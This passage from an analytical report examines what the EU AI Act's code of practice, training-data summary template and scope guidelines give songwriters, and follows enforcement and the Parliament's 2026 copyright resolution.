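Benifei and Michael McNamara, who together chaired the Parliament's working group on the Act, then called the code a "compromise that retains core protections", as MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025) reported on 16 July. They acknowledged the lobbying and geopolitical pressure during the drafting but urged every provider to sign the code and implement it in full, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. The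 two had hosted the creators' campaign event in May.

Benifei may have supported the code without withdrawing his earlier objections. With the text finished and Meta about to refuse to sign, he could prefer that companies sign it even if he thought it weaker than it should have been. His approval is still awkward for the coalition, because he had negotiated the Act and was sympathetic to creators, yet thought the code protected copyright in important ways. Voss's criticism gives Lindvall only limited support, because the group's best-documented complaints were about risk assessment, public transparency and the Parliament's exclusion, not opt-outs or piracy.

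Voss supports creators much more clearly in his draft report on copyright and generative AI, which Lindvall welcomed. MLex's *AI firms should face irrebuttable presumption of copyright use, EU lawmaker says* (2025) reports that, under his proposal, a company that failed to meet certain transparency obligations would be presumed to have trained on protected works, even if it could prove that it had not. This would give companies a strong reason to disclose their sources. But the report was non-binding, and neither the AI Act nor the code contained such a presumption.

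## What the final texts gave creators, and what followed

### The code's copyright chapter

The final code's copyright chapter contains five measures. A company that signs it promises to keep a written copyright policy, to copy only lawfully accessible content when it crawls the web, and to respect opt-outs. It also promises to reduce the risk that its model reproduces protected works, and to give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain.

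Lindvall called these commitments weak. Whether they are weak depends partly on which draft they are compared with. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, was more demanding in several places than the version that followed in March. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) described their new copyright section as simpler and clearer, but some of what they simplified had been useful to creators.

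| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Keep a policy and publish a summary | Keep a policy; publishing a summary is only encouraged | Same as third draft |
| Piracy sites | Reasonable measures to avoid widely known sites | Reasonable efforts to avoid sites that courts or authorities recognise as such | Avoid officially recognised sites |
| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | Best efforts to comply | Best efforts, for standard or agreed methods | Comply with standard or agreed methods |
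| Information on handling opt-outs | Publish it | Reasonable measures to make it available | Publish it and notify rightsholders of changes |
| Third-party datasets | Seek assurances, check samples | Reasonable efforts to learn whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No measure |
| Infringing output | Best efforts to prevent it | Reasonable efforts against repeated infringement | Appropriate technical safeguards |
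| Complaints | About the use of specific works | About breaches of the code | About breaches of the code, with a promise to act on them |

Creators did lose the requirement for a published summary, but in March rather than July. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* noted at the time that publication was "no longer mandatory".

The final wording on piracy is firmer because the experts removed "reasonable efforts". However, signatories only have to avoid sites that a court or public authority in Europe has recognised as persistent infringers on a commercial scale. The coalition's March complaint about stolen recordings on ordinary websites therefore still applies.

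The change on opt-outs has a similar limit. Signatories must now comply with opt-out methods other than robots.txt, but only if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are widely used and the parties have agreed on them in EU-level talks. A songwriter who refuses in her website's terms and conditions gains little from this, although the code does not affect her legal right to refuse in any appropriate way.

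Creators lost most clearly on third-party datasets. The second draft would have had companies ask whoever compiled a dataset for assurances, consider whether those were plausible and, if necessary, examine random samples. The final code only notes that copyright law still applies to such data. This is a large gap, because a song collected by someone else's crawler is just as useful for training.

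Signatories must now deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, so the complaints procedure is no longer quite the "empty gesture" that the coalition saw in the third draft. But the second draft would have let a songwriter object simply that a company had trained on her song. Under the final code, she has to show that the company broke one of its commitments.

Lindvall's description therefore fits the lack of checks on datasets better than the measures on piracy sites or infringing output. The code states that following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law.

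### What a songwriter can learn from the template

Under the European Commission's template, how much a company must disclose depends on where it got the data:

- **Public datasets:** The company must name and link to every large one. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of one type, such as audio, that the company used.
- **Scraped websites:** The company must name its crawlers, give the dates of collection and list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content it took. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
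- **Licensed data:** The company only has to tick boxes to show that it has licences and whether they cover text, images, audio or video. It doesn't have to name the licensors.
- **Other private datasets:** The company names the main ones if they are already publicly known and otherwise gives a general description.

Suppose a songwriter has put one song on her own website and wants to know whether an AI company trained on it. The company scraped one million domains, so it must list 100,000. Her site, with a single recording and a page of lyrics, ranks about 700,000th and is not on the list. She cannot conclude that the company did not scrape her site, because the list omits 900,000 of the domains it scraped. A small company could list only 1,000 domains.

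The list includes the platform, but only as a domain name. If the platform hosts 50 million songs and the company copied two million of them at random, there is a 4% chance that hers was among them. The entry would look the same if the company had copied all 50 million. If her label had licensed the recording to the company, the form would show only that the company had a licence for some audio.

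She might have more luck with public datasets. If the company used 400,000 hours of audio from such datasets, it must name any that contributed more than 12,000 hours, but it could leave a 10,000-hour dataset unnamed. She could download the named datasets and search for her song.

She can also check her own website's server records for the company's crawlers, if she has kept them, or ask the company whether it used content from her site. The Commission recommends that providers answer such requests from rightsholders about domains that aren't on the list. If her site contains only one song, an honest yes would nearly confirm that the company used it. But answering is voluntary, and some members of GESAC had already written to AI companies without getting a reply.

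Lindvall was right, then, that the template is too general for most authors. A songwriter can use it to find out that a company may have used her work, but rarely to confirm it.

That alone doesn't put the template in conflict with the Act. Recital 107 suggests only a narrative explanation for sources other than the main data collections, and a list of 100,000 domains arguably goes further.

Creators could more plausibly use the recital to demand the names of large private databases than a list of individual songs. The recital's example expressly includes "large private or public databases", yet the template does not require companies to name any licensed database, or any other private database that isn't already publicly known. The Commission can answer that the recital also protects trade secrets and that its example does not create a duty.

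### Music generators under the guidelines

Lindvall's greatest worry was that Suno and Udio would fall outside the rules altogether. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a two-part test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if:

1. its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, which are individual calculations, and
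2. it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

The Commission chose the number because developers use roughly that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) on a large amount of data. The test is only a first indication, because a model that passes is not general-purpose if it does only a narrow set of tasks well, and one that fails can still qualify if it is versatile enough.

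One of the Commission's examples of a model outside the rules generates music from text prompts that include lyrics. The Commission does not consider it a general-purpose model if making music is all it can do competently, even though it passes both parts of the test. Its training took 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold, and the Commission treats sung lyrics as speech.

That sounds very much like Suno and Udio, so Lindvall read the guidelines correctly. However, they don't name either company, and whether the training summary requirement applies depends on what each model can do. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a company that makes only a music generator has little reason to expect a demand for a training summary.

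The Commission's reasoning is open to challenge. It treats text-to-image models as general-purpose because they can produce a wide range of pictures for many different tasks. A music model can also produce a fairly wide range of work, including pop songs, film scores and advertising jingles. Recital 99 of the Act, which the guidelines quote, lists audio alongside text, images and video among the typical outputs of large general-purpose models. Copyright law protects both illustrators and songwriters, but currently an illustrator can expect a training summary for a large image generator, while a songwriter cannot expect one for a music generator.

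### The coalition's verdict

The creators' coalition responded to the three documents on 30 July 2025, three days before the duties began to apply. In a joint statement published on the European Publishers Council's website, its members rejected any claim that the code was balanced or that the template would provide sufficient transparency. They called this "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives". They also said the Commission had largely ignored their feedback, to the sole benefit of AI companies, and was selling out sectors that employ nearly 17 million people.

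Music Business Worldwide's *Creative industries slam EU AI Act implementation as ‘betrayal’* lists CISAC, ICMP, IFPI and IMPALA among the groups behind the statement and reports that they wanted the Commission to revisit the whole package. In her interview three weeks later, Lindvall used milder language than the coalition's "betrayal".

The coalition had good grounds to criticize the template, which doesn't let most rightsholders tell whether their works were used for training. Its complaint that feedback was ignored is less fair when applied to the code, because the experts strengthened several measures after the coalition rejected the third draft.

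### Enforcement and the first summaries

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

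Copyright was a large part of this first round. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the regulators asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright, but she did not name them. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one, then a fine if it still does not reply.

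By then, many developers had published only sketchy information about their training data, or none at all, according to Euractiv. Some had filled in the template, including the developers of the Apertus model, whose *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (Swiss National AI Institute, 2026) was last updated on 17 July. In 2025 creators had argued mostly about what the template should contain, but its content was only part of their problem, since a year later the Commission was still pressing companies to complete it.

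Songwriters can now take some complaints to the AI Office instead of a court. Its new complaint tool is open to any person or organisation, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese-language report for the business news outlet Yicai. This partly answers Lindvall's objection that authors' only recourse is to sue. A songwriter could report a missing or incomplete summary of training data, but the AI Office will not check whether her song is in that data.

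The Commission had said it might review the template before enforcement began. The July 2025 version was still in force when the European Parliament took up the subject in March 2026.

### The Parliament's presumption of use

On 10 March 2026, the Parliament adopted the resolution that had begun as Axel Voss's draft report. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) is more favourable to the code than the coalition had been. Members welcomed "the direction of travel" in its copyright chapter but noted that shortcomings remained. They urged signatories to make their copyright policies public and to handle complaints within a set time. They also asked the Commission to revise the code, the guidelines and the template regularly.

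On transparency, the Parliament went much further than the template. It wanted providers to publish an itemised list of every protected work they had used for training, and it denied that merely identifying other people's content reveals a trade secret. A provider that did not fully meet the resolution's transparency demands would be presumed to have used the protected works in question. Voss had proposed a presumption that companies could not rebut, but the final resolution would let them prove that they did not use a work. A rightsholder who won in court could recover reasonable legal costs from the provider.

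The presumption would shift the burden of proof from the songwriter with one song on two websites to the company, which would have to show from its records that her song was not among the two million it took from the platform. But the presumption depends on duties that current law does not impose. A company could fill in the Commission's template perfectly without providing anything close to an itemised list.

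AI companies have reason to object. Google had already warned that the code could expose trade secrets, and a list of every work would reveal much more than a list of domains. A company that had trained on other people's datasets without tracking their contents would also find it hard to prove that it had not used a song. Creators could reply that the presumption is meant to make companies keep better records.

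The resolution is not binding, and only the Commission can propose the legislation the Parliament wants. In September 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on possible copyright measures, which covered the use of protected content in AI and closed on 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

Courts have meanwhile begun to address how far the text and data mining exception reaches, which the AI Act left open. In November 2025, in a case brought by the German collecting society GEMA, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised, and that the exception did not cover this. In a case between the publisher Like Company and Google, a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the exception applies to training a chatbot's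 model.

### Lindvall's request for a new legal framework

Lindvall said that creators "cannot wait for courts to decide policy" when she opened ECSA's conference *Authors’ Rights and Music Streaming in the Age of AI* on 2 June 2026. Virkkunen, whose department had overseen the code, spoke next.

Lindvall backed the Parliament's presumption of use and its call for "an additional legal framework". She wanted the framework to provide fair pay, apply EU copyright law to every service operating in the EU and deal with AI output that replaces human work. She also wanted collecting societies to be able to get payment for small creators as well as famous ones, since the few existing licensing deals had mostly involved major labels. She cited an April report from the streaming service Deezer that it received 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 44% of all uploads, to show how much AI music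 songwriters now compete with.

This request differed from the one in the coalition's 2025 campaign, which asked the Commission only to stay true to the Act. Applying the Act faithfully could have led to a more detailed template and perhaps the inclusion of music generators, but not to a presumption of use or a payment to songwriters, because Article 53 provides for neither.

In June, Lindvall called the existing framework "fundamentally flawed", so applying it better would not have been enough for her. She also said she was not asking for more regulation, which is hard to reconcile with a new legislative initiative. She probably meant that new rules would restore a balance that AI companies had upset by stretching an exception meant for researchers.

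Lindvall's position had shifted gradually, since she had already welcomed Voss's draft in August 2025. That year she and her allies could still present their demands as implementing a law the EU had passed, but by June 2026 she was asking for new legislation, which the Commission had not yet proposed.
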